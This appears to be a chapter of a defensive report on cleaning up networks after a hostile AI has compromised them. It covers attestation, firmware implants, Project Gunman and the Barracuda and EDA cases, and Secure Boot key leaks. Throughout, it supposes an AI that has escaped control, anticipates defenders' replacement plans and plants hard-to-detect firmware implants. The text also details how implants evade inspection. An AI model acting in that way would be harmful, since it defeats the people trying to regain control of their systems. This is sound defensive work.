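The calculation is a polynomial. If vᵢ is the content of memory word i, the device computes

H = (v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + (v₂ ⊕ s₂)x² + … (mod p)

where p is a large prime, x is a random number and the device derives each sᵢ from the other random numbers. The fastest method is Horner's rule, which repeatedly multiplies a running total by x and adds the next term. For example, it computes 2x² + 3x + 5 as (2x + 3)x + 5. Gligor and Woo proved that, in a detailed model of a processor, an attacker has at most a 3/p chance of getting the right answer with less memory or in less time. An implant needs some of both, so it would make the answer wrong or late.

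All the devices must run the test at the same time. Otherwise, a network card that had finished could help an infected disk controller pass, or a controller that hadn't yet been tested could reinfect the card. For a computer with up to 16 such devices and 32-bit words, the chance that malware survives one run is below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. A second run reduces it to below 2⁻⁴⁶. The verifier then uses an ordinary hash to check the few bits that the polynomial doesn't cover.

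This probability holds only if the verifier has correct specifications for each device, including its exact memory size and speed. An implant could hide in an undocumented memory chip. The method also needs true random numbers and a verifier wired directly to the machine.

Gligor and Woo measured only the calculation, which took close to 700 seconds for 512 MB on a small ARM board. They found that an attacker could gain time by loading data into the processor's caches (small, fast memories) beforehand, so the verifier must have the caches cleared or switched off. Switching them off made the calculation 53 times slower, which would turn 700 seconds into about ten hours.

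The first working prototype came six years later, in *TrustCheckpoints* (Doku and Dinda, 2025). They tested 192 KB of fast memory on another ARM board by scanning it 500 times in 9.6 seconds. They simulated the smallest possible implant, a single instruction that has to move in and out of slower memory on each pass. This added one to four thousandths of a second, several times the normal variation. Their tests detected all the simulated attacks, with false alarm rates from zero to 9% depending on the statistical method. Scanning all 4 GB took about 28 minutes, but the evidence for that scan is weaker because one of the two statistical tests did not clearly separate the attack from normal runs.

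Defenders would find the prototype's assumptions hard to meet after a wide compromise. Someone has to measure the normal timing on a reference device that is already trustworthy. Any component that can write to memory by itself must be trusted or switched off. Ordinary PCs also have firmware that can interrupt the processor at any moment, and Doku and Dinda consider it impossible to validate. For now, these methods could help with sensors and simple controllers but not with most laptops and servers.

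### When to inspect, rebuild or replace

For most machines, the choice is to keep a computer that has passed inspection, rebuild its software from a known-good copy or replace the hardware. A simple rule is to choose the option with the lowest value of

cost + (chance that an implant remains × loss if it does)

The machine in the earlier example has a 9% chance of infection after a clean scan. Suppose rebuilding it costs $500 and leaves a 1% chance, because the implant might be in firmware, and replacing it costs $2,000 and leaves a 0.1% chance. These invented figures show how the best choice changes with the machine's importance.

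| Loss if an implant remains | Keep | Rebuild | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $90 | $510 | $2,001 |
| $100,000 | $9,000 | $1,500 | $2,100 |
| $10 million | $900,000 | $100,500 | $12,000 |

Rebuilding becomes the cheapest option when the loss from a surviving implant would exceed $6,250, and replacement when it would exceed about $167,000. If the attacker had tested the implant against the scanner, the threshold for rebuilding would fall to roughly $1,000. This loss includes damage to every other machine the implant could reach, so isolating a computer makes it safer to keep.

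The reason to assume total compromise is that the probabilities in this rule may be badly wrong. If an attacker can test its implants and place them in several layers, a clean scan is very weak evidence that the system is clean, and one mistake can reinfect the network. Investigation also takes time and may not give a clear answer, which is why Hugging Face chose to rebuild so many of its systems.

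The argument against assuming that a system is still compromised is that the assumption can cost more than the attack. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a small agency in the US Commerce Department, faced this problem after a malware incident in December 2011. HuffPost's *Commerce Dept. Wasted $2.7 Million In 'Misunderstanding' Over Hacker Threat* reports that officials "remained convinced that there could be extremely persistent malware somewhere" in the network. No scan could rule this out, so they had no obvious point at which to stop.

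The Economic Development Administration (EDA) destroyed more than $170,000 of equipment, including keyboards and mice, according to Federal News Network's *EDA's overreaction to cyber attack highlights every agency's challenge*. CNNMoney (2013) reports that EDA paid a contractor $823,000 to investigate, while another affected agency removed the same routine malware within weeks. EDA's response cost more than $2.7 million in total, over half of its IT budget for fiscal 2012. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded in *Malware Infections on EDA's Systems Were Overstated* (2013) that EDA had based its main decisions on inaccurate information. Nextgov (2013) adds that the eventual repairs took five weeks, after a year of looking for infections that did not exist. EDA officials responded that they had acted out of caution and kept the agency's work going.

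EDA's mistake was believing, without good evidence, that it faced a sophisticated attacker. After a confirmed intrusion by a capable AI, the same suspicion would be much more reasonable, but acting on it would cost far more. EDA was able to borrow laptops from the Census Bureau, but organizations couldn't borrow from each other if they all assumed total compromise at once.

A workable compromise is to treat the machines that could reinfect everything else as infected. These include build servers, administrators' workstations and the computers that hold signing keys. Defenders would rebuild or replace them first, even if scans find nothing. They could keep less important machines that pass inspection, as long as those machines stay on a separate network and cannot send software or commands to the rebuilt ones.

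## Replacing all suspect equipment: Project Gunman and later cases

Replacing a machine removes any implant in it, including one that nobody has found. Replacement works only if the new machine is clean and stays clean. The best-documented attempt to do this for a whole site is Project Gunman, in which the NSA replaced electronic equipment throughout the American embassy in Moscow in 1984.

### The warning and the plan

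In August 1983 the NSA learned that an ally had found a Soviet bug in equipment at one of its embassies. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, does not name the ally. According to Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, it was France, which had found the bug in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy that January.

NSA analysts examined the device and concluded that the Soviet Union had probably made more, because producing the components required a large, modern industry. They also thought that only the best technicians would find such a bug by taking the equipment apart. The NSA therefore planned to replace the embassy's equipment and bring the old machines home to examine them more thoroughly than anyone could on site.

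President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. Very few officials knew of it, because the NSA wanted to keep the Soviets from interfering. The Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring technicians who investigated bugs in embassies. Walter Deeley, who ran communications security at the NSA, gave the staff 100 days to replace the teletypes, printers, computers, cipher machines and copiers, or, in Maneki's words, "almost anything that plugged into a wall socket".

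### Ten tons in, eleven tons out

The embassy had no central inventory. Departments had tailored the software on their computers, so the NSA could not simply swap one Wang computer for another. The diagrams the NSA obtained often did not match the machines suppliers delivered. An inventory team might have alerted the Soviets, so the NSA sent telecommunications staff to collect the details instead.

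The NSA bought about 40% of the replacements and found the other 60% in its own stock and elsewhere. Typewriters were the main shortage. The embassy needed 250 IBM Selectrics that would run on Soviet electricity, but European suppliers had none and IBM's factory in Kentucky had sold most of its stock. The NSA got only 50, which went to the most sensitive offices.

Before shipping anything, staff tested each machine, x-rayed it and took it apart to record its details. They kept these records so that they could later bring a machine back from Moscow and check whether anyone had altered it. They also protected the shipment in several ways:

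- They coated some components with a material that would show signs of tampering.
- They sealed the equipment in special plastic bags that the Soviet Union could not reproduce.
- They fastened the crates with staples and seals that carried microscopic markings.
- They put light sensors in the trailers to record the date whenever someone opened a door.

The equipment left in May 1984 with two couriers and waited under American guard in Frankfurt until it could fly to Moscow in stages. Large spring deliveries were normal because the embassy's outdoor hoist froze every winter. After the first day, the Soviets switched off the elevator for "preventive maintenance", and staff had to carry most of the load by hand. About 10 tons went in and 11 tons came out. The ambassador, who had learned of the project from a handwritten note, told employees they were getting an upgrade.

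As far as the NSA knows, the Soviets did not interfere with any of the equipment on either journey.

### How the NSA found the bugs

About 25 people searched the returned equipment. They inspected and x-rayed each item, then compared the images with records of unaltered examples. On July 23, 1984, a technician working alone in the evening noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a typewriter and x-rayed the whole machine.

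His colleagues argued the next morning about whether he had found a bug, since some typewriters had memory that could account for extra circuits. They were persuaded because the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine and looked solid to the naked eye. The technician said he had found the bug by luck and could easily have missed it after so many days of looking at x-rays.

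A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character to the paper. Six metal arms control the ball, and typing each character moves a different combination of them. The Soviets had replaced these arms with copies that had magnets in their tips, and sensors in a bar inside the typewriter detected the movements. The bug stored up to eight characters, then sent them by radio to a listening post in a very short burst. It could not detect the space bar and some other keys, and its signals left some characters ambiguous. The NSA worked out how the Soviets could have used probability to recover the text.

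Six of the 44 typewriters returned from Moscow contained bugs. The NSA then trained other agencies' staff to look for them, and inspections found seven more bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate, making 16 in total. The first had arrived in October 1976, so the operation had run for almost eight years.

The project depended heavily on inspection. More than half of the bugged typewriters in Moscow were among the machines that the NSA had not replaced. If it had shipped in 50 new typewriters and scrapped the old ones without examining them, seven bugs would have stayed in the embassy and nobody would have known to look for them.

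### Why earlier inspections failed

American inspectors had come close to discovering the bugs before. In 1978 they found an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out its purpose. A technician also examined typewriters that year but x-rayed only the motor and electrical starting parts. The technician assumed a bug would draw power from them, but the bugs of that period ran on batteries.

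The Soviets had also designed the bug to defeat the usual searches. It transmitted close to the frequencies of local television stations, it filtered out the signals that one type of American detector looked for, and its operators could switch it off remotely when inspectors were nearby.

Maneki reports that Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs had the typewriters. A skilled technician could fit one in about half an hour. Installation at that stage explains why the comparison with known standards worked, because IBM's own machines were clean and anything extra in an embassy typewriter stood out.

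The same route stayed open after the ally's warning. According to Maneki's count of the deliveries, four of the bugged typewriters reached Moscow in January 1984, when the NSA was already planning to replace the equipment. In 1988 the State Department opened a facility to inspect and package all office equipment of this kind before sending it overseas.

The FBI tried to find out who had used the bugged machines but could not, because the State Department destroyed its records every two years. The US government therefore never learned exactly which documents the Soviets had read.

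### The new embassy building

Replacement is harder when the bugs are built into the building. The United States began building new embassy offices in Moscow in 1979. Soviet workers made concrete sections away from the site, where Americans could not watch them, and Soviet intelligence put listening devices in the structure. Maneki describes the building as "riddled with bugs" and says the US government eventually rejected it.

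Work on the new American embassy building in Moscow stopped in 1985, and American officials argued for years about whether to demolish it. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador plans of the bugs. The plans could help searchers find bugs but could not prove that there were no others.

In the end, the United States kept most of the building. American crews removed the top two floors and built four new ones with materials from the United States. The embassy opened in 2000 with its secret work on the new floors. Defenders of a computer network can similarly build a small part from sources they control and keep sensitive work out of the rest.

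### Barracuda's mail appliances

In 2023 the American company Barracuda told customers to replace devices that it had already patched. The devices were Email Security Gateways, computers that scan an organization's incoming mail. Attackers whom investigators linked to China had been breaking into them since October 2022 by sending emails with specially named attachments.

Barracuda first tried to repair the devices remotely. According to its updates (Barracuda, 2023), it learned of strange traffic on May 18, patched every device on May 20 and sent the compromised ones a script on May 21 to block the intruders. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) report in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* that the attackers altered their implants by May 22 to withstand the repairs, and over the next two days were active on victims' devices in at least 16 countries. Almost a third of the affected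 organizations were government agencies.

On June 6 Barracuda announced that compromised devices "must be immediately replaced regardless of patch version level". It supplied the replacements free, which was affordable because, according to a statement in Cybersecurity Help's *Barracuda hackers anticipated ESG patch and deployed new backdoors to maintain access*, only 5% of the devices were compromised.

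In August the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) went further, describing the patches as ineffective and advising customers to remove all the devices. Barracuda's security chief told Cybersecurity Dive that the patch had fully fixed the flaw and that the company recommended replacing compromised devices "out of an abundance of caution". Barracuda and Mandiant, the security company it had hired, had found no new break-ins through the flaw since the patch.

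Both sides agreed that compromised devices had to be removed, but they disagreed about the other 95%. Whether those devices also had to be removed depends on how reliably anyone could tell them from the compromised ones. The FBI warned that scanning a device might not reveal a break-in, because the attackers had often hidden the evidence, and told customers to check their network logs as well. One implant hid other malicious programs from the device's own list of running programs. The 5% figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

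Customers who replaced their devices also had to search their other computers and replace stolen passwords and certificates, because the attackers had taken these from some devices and moved from there into victims' networks. CISA found that one implant was stored in the device's database, so an owner who copied that database to a new device could have copied the implant too.

The replacements also ran the same kind of software as the originals. In December 2023 the same attackers used a different flaw, in a component that scanned spreadsheets, to put new versions of their implants on a small number of the devices. This time Barracuda patched the devices remotely and told customers they did not need to do anything.

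### Destroying equipment without examining it

The Economic Development Administration (EDA) also set out to replace everything, in an overreaction to a routine infection. Techdirt's *Your Tax Dollars At Work* reports that the infection was on two computers, but EDA's chief information officer decided to destroy all of the agency's IT equipment, and its managers agreed.

EDA stopped destroying equipment only because it ran out of money, and it intended to continue when it had more. Securosis' *How Not to Handle a Malware Outbreak* quotes the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's finding that by August 1, 2012, EDA had destroyed televisions and cameras as well as computers and still had over $3 million of equipment left. The $170,000 of equipment already destroyed was only about a twentieth of the total by value, so destroying it would have done little to remove a persistent attacker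 even if there had been one. The Office of Inspector General recommended that EDA destroy nothing more.

The NSA had started with better evidence, since it had a Soviet bug from an ally's embassy. It also kept the equipment it removed, and examining the old typewriters showed how the bug worked and where else to look. A similar examination at EDA could have shown that the malware was ordinary, but nobody could examine the machines EDA had already destroyed.

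### Whether the 1984 method would work after a global compromise

Project Gunman relied above all on a clean supplier. The Soviets could reach the typewriters in transit but apparently not in IBM's factory, so the NSA could trust new machines if it guarded them on the way. Seals and couriers would not protect against a hostile AI that had altered chip designs, factory computers or firmware files, because the equipment could already contain an implant when it was packed.

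Comparing equipment with a known standard would also be less effective. The Soviet bug was a physical object that an x-ray could show. A firmware implant changes only the data stored in a chip, so the altered device would look the same as a clean one on an x-ray. Defenders would have to compare the stored data instead, using a reference copy from before the last clean date.

The embassy was also a single building, yet even with the president's support and most of the equipment already in stock, the NSA could find only a fifth of the typewriters it wanted. After a global compromise, hospitals, banks, power companies and the chip factories themselves would need new equipment at once, and someone would have to decide who got it first.

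An AI that could read purchase orders and shipping records would see a large replacement coming and could prepare for it. SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack* describes how human attackers prepared for the Barracuda clean-up by planting extra implants on selected victims' devices. Defenders could still plan a small replacement secretly, in person and on paper, much as the NSA informed the ambassador, but they could not hide orders for millions of computers from the systems that process those orders. Secrecy would matter less if containment had already cut the AI off from those systems.

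A secretary could start work on a new Selectric immediately, but a new server needs files, settings and accounts from the old one, any of which might carry an implant or let the attacker back in. Defenders who replace the hardware therefore still have to decide which data to copy.

Replacement is most promising for a small number of machines, such as those that build software or hold signing keys. For these, defenders might find enough equipment in warehouses that was made and boxed before the last clean date, and they could guard it with the same coatings, seals and sensors that the NSA used.

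## Implants in firmware that survive reinstallation

An organization that cannot replace all its equipment has to clean the computers it owns. The usual method is to wipe the disk and reinstall the operating system. This leaves the firmware unchanged, so an implant in the motherboard's firmware can alter the new operating system as it loads.

### Where code can persist

A single computer may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with firmware of their own, as Regenscheid (2017) notes in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. Even some fans and power supplies have them. These are the places that matter most in a clean-up:

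| Location | What code there can reach | Who can change it | Can the owner read it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot partition, a small area of the disk that holds the boot loader | The operating system as it loads | Anyone with administrator rights | Yes, by connecting the disk to another computer, unless the drive's own firmware is infected |
| Motherboard flash chip | The boot loader, the operating system and main memory | The manufacturer's update program, or an attacker who finds a flaw or a weak setting | Usually, with external equipment |
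| Server management controller, which lets staff run a server remotely | The server's power, screen, keyboard and disks, even when the operating system is off | Administrators over the network, or software on the server | Sometimes, if it has a separate flash chip |
| Drive firmware | Everything the computer stores or loads | Software that knows the maker's update commands, though many newer drives also require a signature | Rarely, because no standard command does this |
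| Network card firmware | Network traffic, and main memory unless the processor restricts access | Much the same as for drives | Depends on the card |
| Management engine, a small separate processor built into many PCs | Potentially main memory and the network | The chip maker, whose signature it requires | Partly, because some of its code is permanently inside the chip |

### Implants found in drives, motherboards and servers

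In February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported on attackers it called the Equation Group. Its report, *Equation Group*, describes two modules, recovered from the group's malware, that could rewrite the firmware of more than a dozen brands of hard drive. An implant in that firmware would survive formatting of the drive.

Researchers had documented 500 infections with the group's tools. The Hacker News' *NSA Planted Stuxnet-Type Malware Deep Within Hard Drives Firmware* (2015) says the true number was probably in the tens of thousands, because the malware could delete itself. But the drive modules were extremely rare. Kaspersky thought the group had used them only a few times, since each drive model needs its own altered firmware, and writing it requires the manufacturer's internal documents.

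In September 2018 the Slovak company ESET reported what it called the first implant found in the UEFI firmware of a victim's computer. Most modern motherboards use this type of firmware. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) attributes the implant, also called LoJax, to the Sednit group, also known as Fancy Bear. ESET's investigation began with altered copies of LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program. The attackers used parts of the LoJax malware against a few government organizations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe, and installed the firmware module on at least one computer.

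In spring 2021, a firmware scanner that Kaspersky had added to its products in 2019 detected another motherboard implant, MoonBounce. Kaspersky published the case in January 2022. The attackers had altered an existing component of the firmware instead of adding a new one, and the implant left no trace on the hard drive. Only one computer had it, although several others on the same network carried related malware.

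Later in 2022, Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand* described an implant in Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards. The known victims were private individuals in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia, and Kaspersky told one reader there were only a few. Kaspersky could not determine how their computers were infected. Attackers had been using the implant since late 2016, and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had written about an early version in 2017.

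The best-known server case is iLOBleed, which the Iranian company Amnpardaz reported in December 2021. It infected iLO, the management controller in Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers. Attackers had used it to wipe the servers of Iranian organizations, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* reports that Amnpardaz first saw it in 2020 and had seen it only in Iran.

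Amnpardaz found the implant after the attackers had decided to wipe the disks. According to its report, quoted by a forum user in *Reminder to not expose iLO interfaces due to Implant.ARM.iLOBleed.a rootkit*, the attackers had set the wiping to repeat at intervals. A server with a newly installed operating system would have lost its data again.

### Bootkits on the boot partition

A bootkit is malware that replaces or alters the normal boot loader. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) explains that a bootkit on the boot partition is easier to find than an implant in the motherboard's flash chip, but has almost the same power and doesn't have to get past the chip's protections. Someone had been selling BlackLotus on hacking forums for $5,000 since October 2022. Late that year, ESET noticed one of the bootkit's components in data from customers' computers, and then found six installers.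 It obtained few samples, so it concluded that few attackers were using BlackLotus yet.

BlackLotus worked on fully updated Windows 11 computers, even with Secure Boot enabled, a feature that blocks boot loaders without an approved signature. The attackers supplied an old Microsoft boot program that had a known flaw but still carried a valid signature. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022 but not revoked the old program. ESET points out that revoking widely used boot programs can stop thousands of older computers, recovery images and backups from starting.

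The attackers behind BlackLotus add their own signing key to settings stored on the motherboard, so the key remains after the owner reinstalls Windows or replaces the disk. ESET advises owners to reinstall Windows and then delete the key. Deleting it requires a person at the computer.

Attackers were still exploiting the same flaw in 2026. In October, Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) described a bootkit similar to BlackLotus. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reported that attackers used it in Central Asian diplomatic networks after gaining administrator access. Three months earlier, ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 other Microsoft-signed boot loaders with flaws about ten years old that let attackers bypass Secure Boot.

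The small number of known victims could mean that firmware implants are rare or that few people look for them. Kaspersky called them a blind spot in the security industry. The effort required has probably kept the number down too, because attackers have to adapt an implant to each model of drive or motherboard. A capable AI could do much of that work with little human labor.

### Cleaning a computer from the outside

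When readers asked how to remove CosmicStrand, Kaspersky advised them to rewrite the motherboard's firmware through its own setup menu or with the manufacturer's program. Both methods use the infected computer to clean itself. It is safer to use an external programmer, a small device that connects directly to the flash chip's pins, because none of the suspect computer's software has to run. A careful clean-up would go like this:

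1. Switch off the computer, unplug it and disconnect any battery. A server's management controller keeps running for as long as the power cable is connected.
2. Connect the programmer to the flash chip and to a separate computer that the defenders trust. Read the chip twice to catch errors from a loose connection, and keep a copy as evidence.
3. Compare the copy with the manufacturer's firmware image, obtained from a source the attacker is unlikely to have reached. This could be an old support disc or an identical computer that has been in storage since before the last clean date.
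4. Write the clean image to the chip and clear the stored settings, including any added keys. Then read the chip again to confirm the result.
5. Deal with every other device before switching the computer on. Rewrite the management controller's chip in the same way, replace the drives and remove any cards the computer can do without.
6. Install the operating system from known-good media, with the network cable unplugged.

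The comparison in step 3 can't rely on a single hash of the whole chip, because a chip in use also holds a serial number, settings and logs, so its full contents never match the manufacturer's file. Defenders have to separate the firmware into components and compare each one. This would expose an implant like MoonBounce, which a search for unfamiliar components would miss.

Choosing the clean image for step 4 is also difficult. Regenscheid warns that restoring a version that attackers have already broken into may lead to an "attack/recovery cycle". An image from before the last clean date has this weakness, but the newest image comes from a manufacturer that the AI may have compromised since then. Defenders could install the old image and keep the computer on an isolated network until someone has checked the new one. Old installation discs can also be a problem, because a computer with up-to-date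 revocations may not start from them.

The other devices have to be dealt with before the computer's first start because many network and graphics cards carry a small program that the main processor runs during boot. An infected card could use that program to attack the clean firmware.

Large organizations usually reinstall computers over the network, and a recently published flaw makes this risky. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models at the two companies found it independently. The flaw is in the code that starts a computer from the network, so it exposes servers while administrators reinstall them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). An attacker who can reach a server at that moment can crash it. Taking it over also requires knowing details of its firmware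 version, which an AI that had been inside the network might well have recorded. Nobody had reported an attack by early December, but most servers were still waiting for corrected firmware.

### Where the clean-up fails

An external programmer can only read chips it can connect to. Many controllers store their firmware inside the same chip as the processor and block outside access to it. A hard drive may keep part of its firmware on its disks, where only the drive's controller can read it. In these cases, defenders have to rely on the suspect device to supply a copy of its firmware, and an implant could hide itself by supplying a clean copy.

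iLOBleed did something similar. It blocked firmware updates while showing administrators a fake upgrade process, as Hulshof describes in *DIVD-2021-00039*. An administrator who tried to install clean firmware would have thought the update had worked. The attackers had copied an outdated version of the controller's web page, so an observant administrator could have noticed the difference. A more careful attacker would have copied the current page. HPE (2022) said it had fixed the underlying flaw in 2017, so an update before the infection would have kept this implant out.

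Defenders can limit what a device can do even when they cannot read its firmware. If the main processor encrypts all data before sending it to the drive, infected drive firmware cannot read the files or insert chosen code into them. It can still damage data and tamper with the boot loader, which has to be unencrypted. Starting the computer from separate, trusted media avoids using that boot loader.

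There may be no reference image if the manufacturer published only partial updates, went out of business or stopped supporting the product early. ESET found serious firmware flaws in laptops that were only three to five years old but no longer received fixes. An owner with many identical machines can compare their firmware. A difference would be a reason to investigate, but a match would prove little if the attacker had infected them all.

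Replacing the motherboard avoids the need for a reference image, but the new board could also be infected. Kaspersky told a reader who raised this risk that no method was 100% safe, but that CosmicStrand was rare enough for a new board from a store to be a reasonable choice. After a widespread compromise by an AI, defenders could no longer assume that implants were rare.

### Protect, detect and recover

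NIST's guidelines ask manufacturers to build devices that can resist and repair such attacks themselves. NIST published the final version in May 2018 as Special Publication 800-193. Regenscheid's draft sets out three functions for each device:

- Protection means that the device accepts new firmware only with a valid signature, usually the manufacturer's. It also blocks unauthorized returns to older versions with known flaws.
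- Detection means that a component checks the firmware's hash or signature before the firmware runs. An attack that alters the firmware must not also alter this component.
- Recovery means that the device can restore authentic firmware, either from a protected backup or from a download whose signature it verifies.

A computer is "protected" if every device it needs to start and operate has the protection function. It is "recoverable" if they all have detection and recovery, and "resilient" if they have all three. A simple device may rely on a more capable one for these functions. For example, a server's management controller could check and restore a network card's firmware.

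The draft also allows an unsigned local update if the device can confirm that a person is physically present, for example through a dedicated button. Clicking a button on a remote screen does not count. Requiring physical presence would be a useful barrier against an AI that acts only through networks, but a person with access to the machine could abuse the exception.

Recovery can start automatically or wait for an administrator. Automatic recovery would be faster if an attack hit thousands of computers at once, but it could overwrite evidence. Regenscheid recommends that devices save a copy of the attacked firmware where practical.

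All of this depends on each device's root of trust, which the draft makes the manufacturer's responsibility. If a hostile AI had the manufacturer's signing key, a device could accept an implant as a genuine update, approve it at every start and restore it during recovery. The draft calls for ways to replace a stolen key, but defenders would first have to know it was stolen. The guidelines also don't cover external devices such as keyboards, and older computers without the necessary hardware cannot support these functions.

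### When to discard a device

Discarding a device is usually cheaper if nobody can read its firmware or if a replacement costs less than an expert's time. Most drives and network cards meet at least one of these conditions. Defenders should keep at least a sample of the devices they remove so that it can be examined, as the NSA did with the Moscow typewriters.

For a whole computer, the answer depends on how many of the same model the organization owns. Finding and checking a reference image is a one-time cost for each model, F. If cleaning one computer then costs v and a new one costs p, cleaning n computers is cheaper than replacing them when

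n > F / (p − v)

Suppose the reference image costs $20,000, cleaning takes $200 of labor and parts per laptop, and a new laptop costs $1,000. With these invented figures, cleaning and replacement cost the same at 25 laptops. Cleaning 500 laptops would cost $120,000, compared with $500,000 for new ones. For ten laptops, cleaning would cost $22,000 and replacement $10,000.

The formula assumes that a cleaned computer is as trustworthy as a new one. For a machine that holds signing keys, even a small difference in risk could outweigh the savings from cleaning. If a global shortage raised the price of a laptop to $3,000, cleaning would be cheaper than replacement for as few as eight laptops. Organizations that use the same laptop model could also split the cost of one reference image, but if that image were altered, it could infect all of them.

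## Hardware roots of trust when the vendor may be compromised

Reading a flash chip with an external programmer requires someone to be at each computer. Most modern computers can check their own software each time they start, using keys and code that the manufacturer built into the hardware. This could save defenders a lot of work if the attacker has not compromised the manufacturer.

### Secure boot and measured boot

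Secure boot blocks code that lacks an approved signature. On many PCs it has two parts. Intel Boot Guard checks the motherboard's firmware before it runs, using a key whose hash the manufacturer burned permanently into the hardware. UEFI Secure Boot then checks the boot loader's signature against a list of approved keys that the firmware stores.

Measured boot blocks nothing. It records a hash of each component before running it, so that someone can later find out what ran. The record goes into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or a protected part of the processor. The TPM has special registers called PCRs, which software can't overwrite. Software can only add a new hash to what is already there, by this rule:

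PCR_new = H(PCR_old || H(component))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two values end to end. Suppose a computer starts in three stages, with firmware F, boot loader B and operating system core K, and uses a single register that is zero at power-on:

1. A short piece of start-up code hashes the firmware, sets the register to P₁ = H(0 || H(F)) and runs F.
2. The firmware hashes the boot loader, sets the register to P₂ = H(P₁ || H(B)) and runs B.
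3. The boot loader hashes the operating system core, sets the register to P₃ = H(P₂ || H(K)) and runs K.

Suppose an attacker has replaced B with a hostile boot loader, B*. The firmware records H(B*) before B* runs, so the register holds P₂* = H(P₁ || H(B*)). B* can submit any value x as the hash of what it loads next, but the register will then hold H(P₂* || x). To escape detection, B* would need an x that makes this equal P₃, which is H(P₂ || H(K)). Since P₂* differs from P₂, B* would have to find a second input with the same hash, which no computer could feasibly do by brute force. Restarting the computer clears the register, but the start-up code then measures everything again.

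No lower layer measures the start-up code in step 1. An attacker who controls that code can make it record the hash of the genuine firmware while running a hostile version, and every later value will look right.

### From challenge to signed report

Attestation lets another computer, the verifier, check these records from a distance:

1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number.
2. The device's TPM signs a message containing that number and the current register values. It uses an attestation key whose private half should never leave the chip.
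3. The device returns the signed message, a log of every hash it added to the registers, and a certificate in which the chip's maker vouches for the key.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. A report saved from an earlier, cleaner day fails because it contains the wrong number.
5. The verifier repeats the register calculation using the log. If the result matches the signed value, nobody has removed or reordered an entry. The verifier then compares each hash with a list of known-good ones.

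A good report shows that this key signed these hashes after the verifier sent its challenge. Concluding that the device started with clean software requires several further assumptions:

- The chip maker built a chip that keeps its key secret and updates its registers honestly.
- The issuer of the certificate still controls its own signing key. Anyone who stole that key could generate an attestation key on a laptop and certify it as belonging to a genuine chip.
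- The first code to run measured the next stage correctly.
- The reference hashes belong to harmless software, unlike SolarWinds's hashes for the infected Orion.
- The verifier's own machine is clean. A compromised verifier can approve every report it receives.

The hashes also describe each component as it was when it loaded, so they do not change if an attacker later breaks into the operating system.

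### Leaked Boot Guard keys

In April 2023 a ransomware group attacked MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published 1.5 terabytes of its data. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that the data included four private Boot Guard keys, affecting 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware updates, affecting 57 products. Anyone with a device's Boot Guard key can sign hostile firmware that the device will accept as genuine.

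MSI could not fix this by issuing a new key, because the hash of the old one is permanently in the hardware. Owners can replace the board or stop relying on Boot Guard. Matrosov and Pagani, who work at the firmware security company Binarly, were still finding leaked keys in firmware released in 2025.

One maker's leak can also expose another maker's customers. An Intel key in the MSI archive affected 14 devices from different manufacturers, including HP and Lenovo, according to a conference talk by Binarly (2025). Firmware files posted online in 2022 included five Boot Guard keys, affecting 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Two more keys turned up in 2025 in an update for computers made by Clevo, and Binarly found 15 Gigabyte firmware images that relied on them.

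Attackers can sometimes forge a vendor's signed updates without a leaked key. AMD's processors accept signed updates to their microcode, the internal instructions that control how they carry out each operation. Google's security team found that AMD had protected these signatures with an example key printed in a NIST publication. An attacker with high privileges on a machine could therefore forge an update and change what the processor's instructions do.

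### PKfail

UEFI Secure Boot depends on a master key called the Platform Key. Binarly's *PKfail* revealed in July 2024 that hundreds of products used a test key from American Megatrends International (AMI), which writes firmware for many computer makers. The makers were supposed to replace the key before shipping, and its certificate was labeled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one such key had leaked on GitHub.

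Binarly found 22 untrusted keys on almost 900 devices, in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024, according to Candid.Technology's *UEFI Secure Boot not secure*. Binarly then let the public upload firmware for checking. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reported untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 images, or 7.8%. These images came from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines as well as ordinary PCs. People who suspected a problem were probably more likely to upload their firmware, but Binarly's own collection had a similar rate, about 10%.

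For twelve years, these computers passed their own start-up checks under a test key that their makers had never meant to use. Unlike a Boot Guard key, a Platform Key can be changed. Makers issued new firmware, and CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates the repair of security flaws, lists a tool that replaces the test keys. Binarly found no affected devices among those released in early 2025.

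### Attacks on confidential computing

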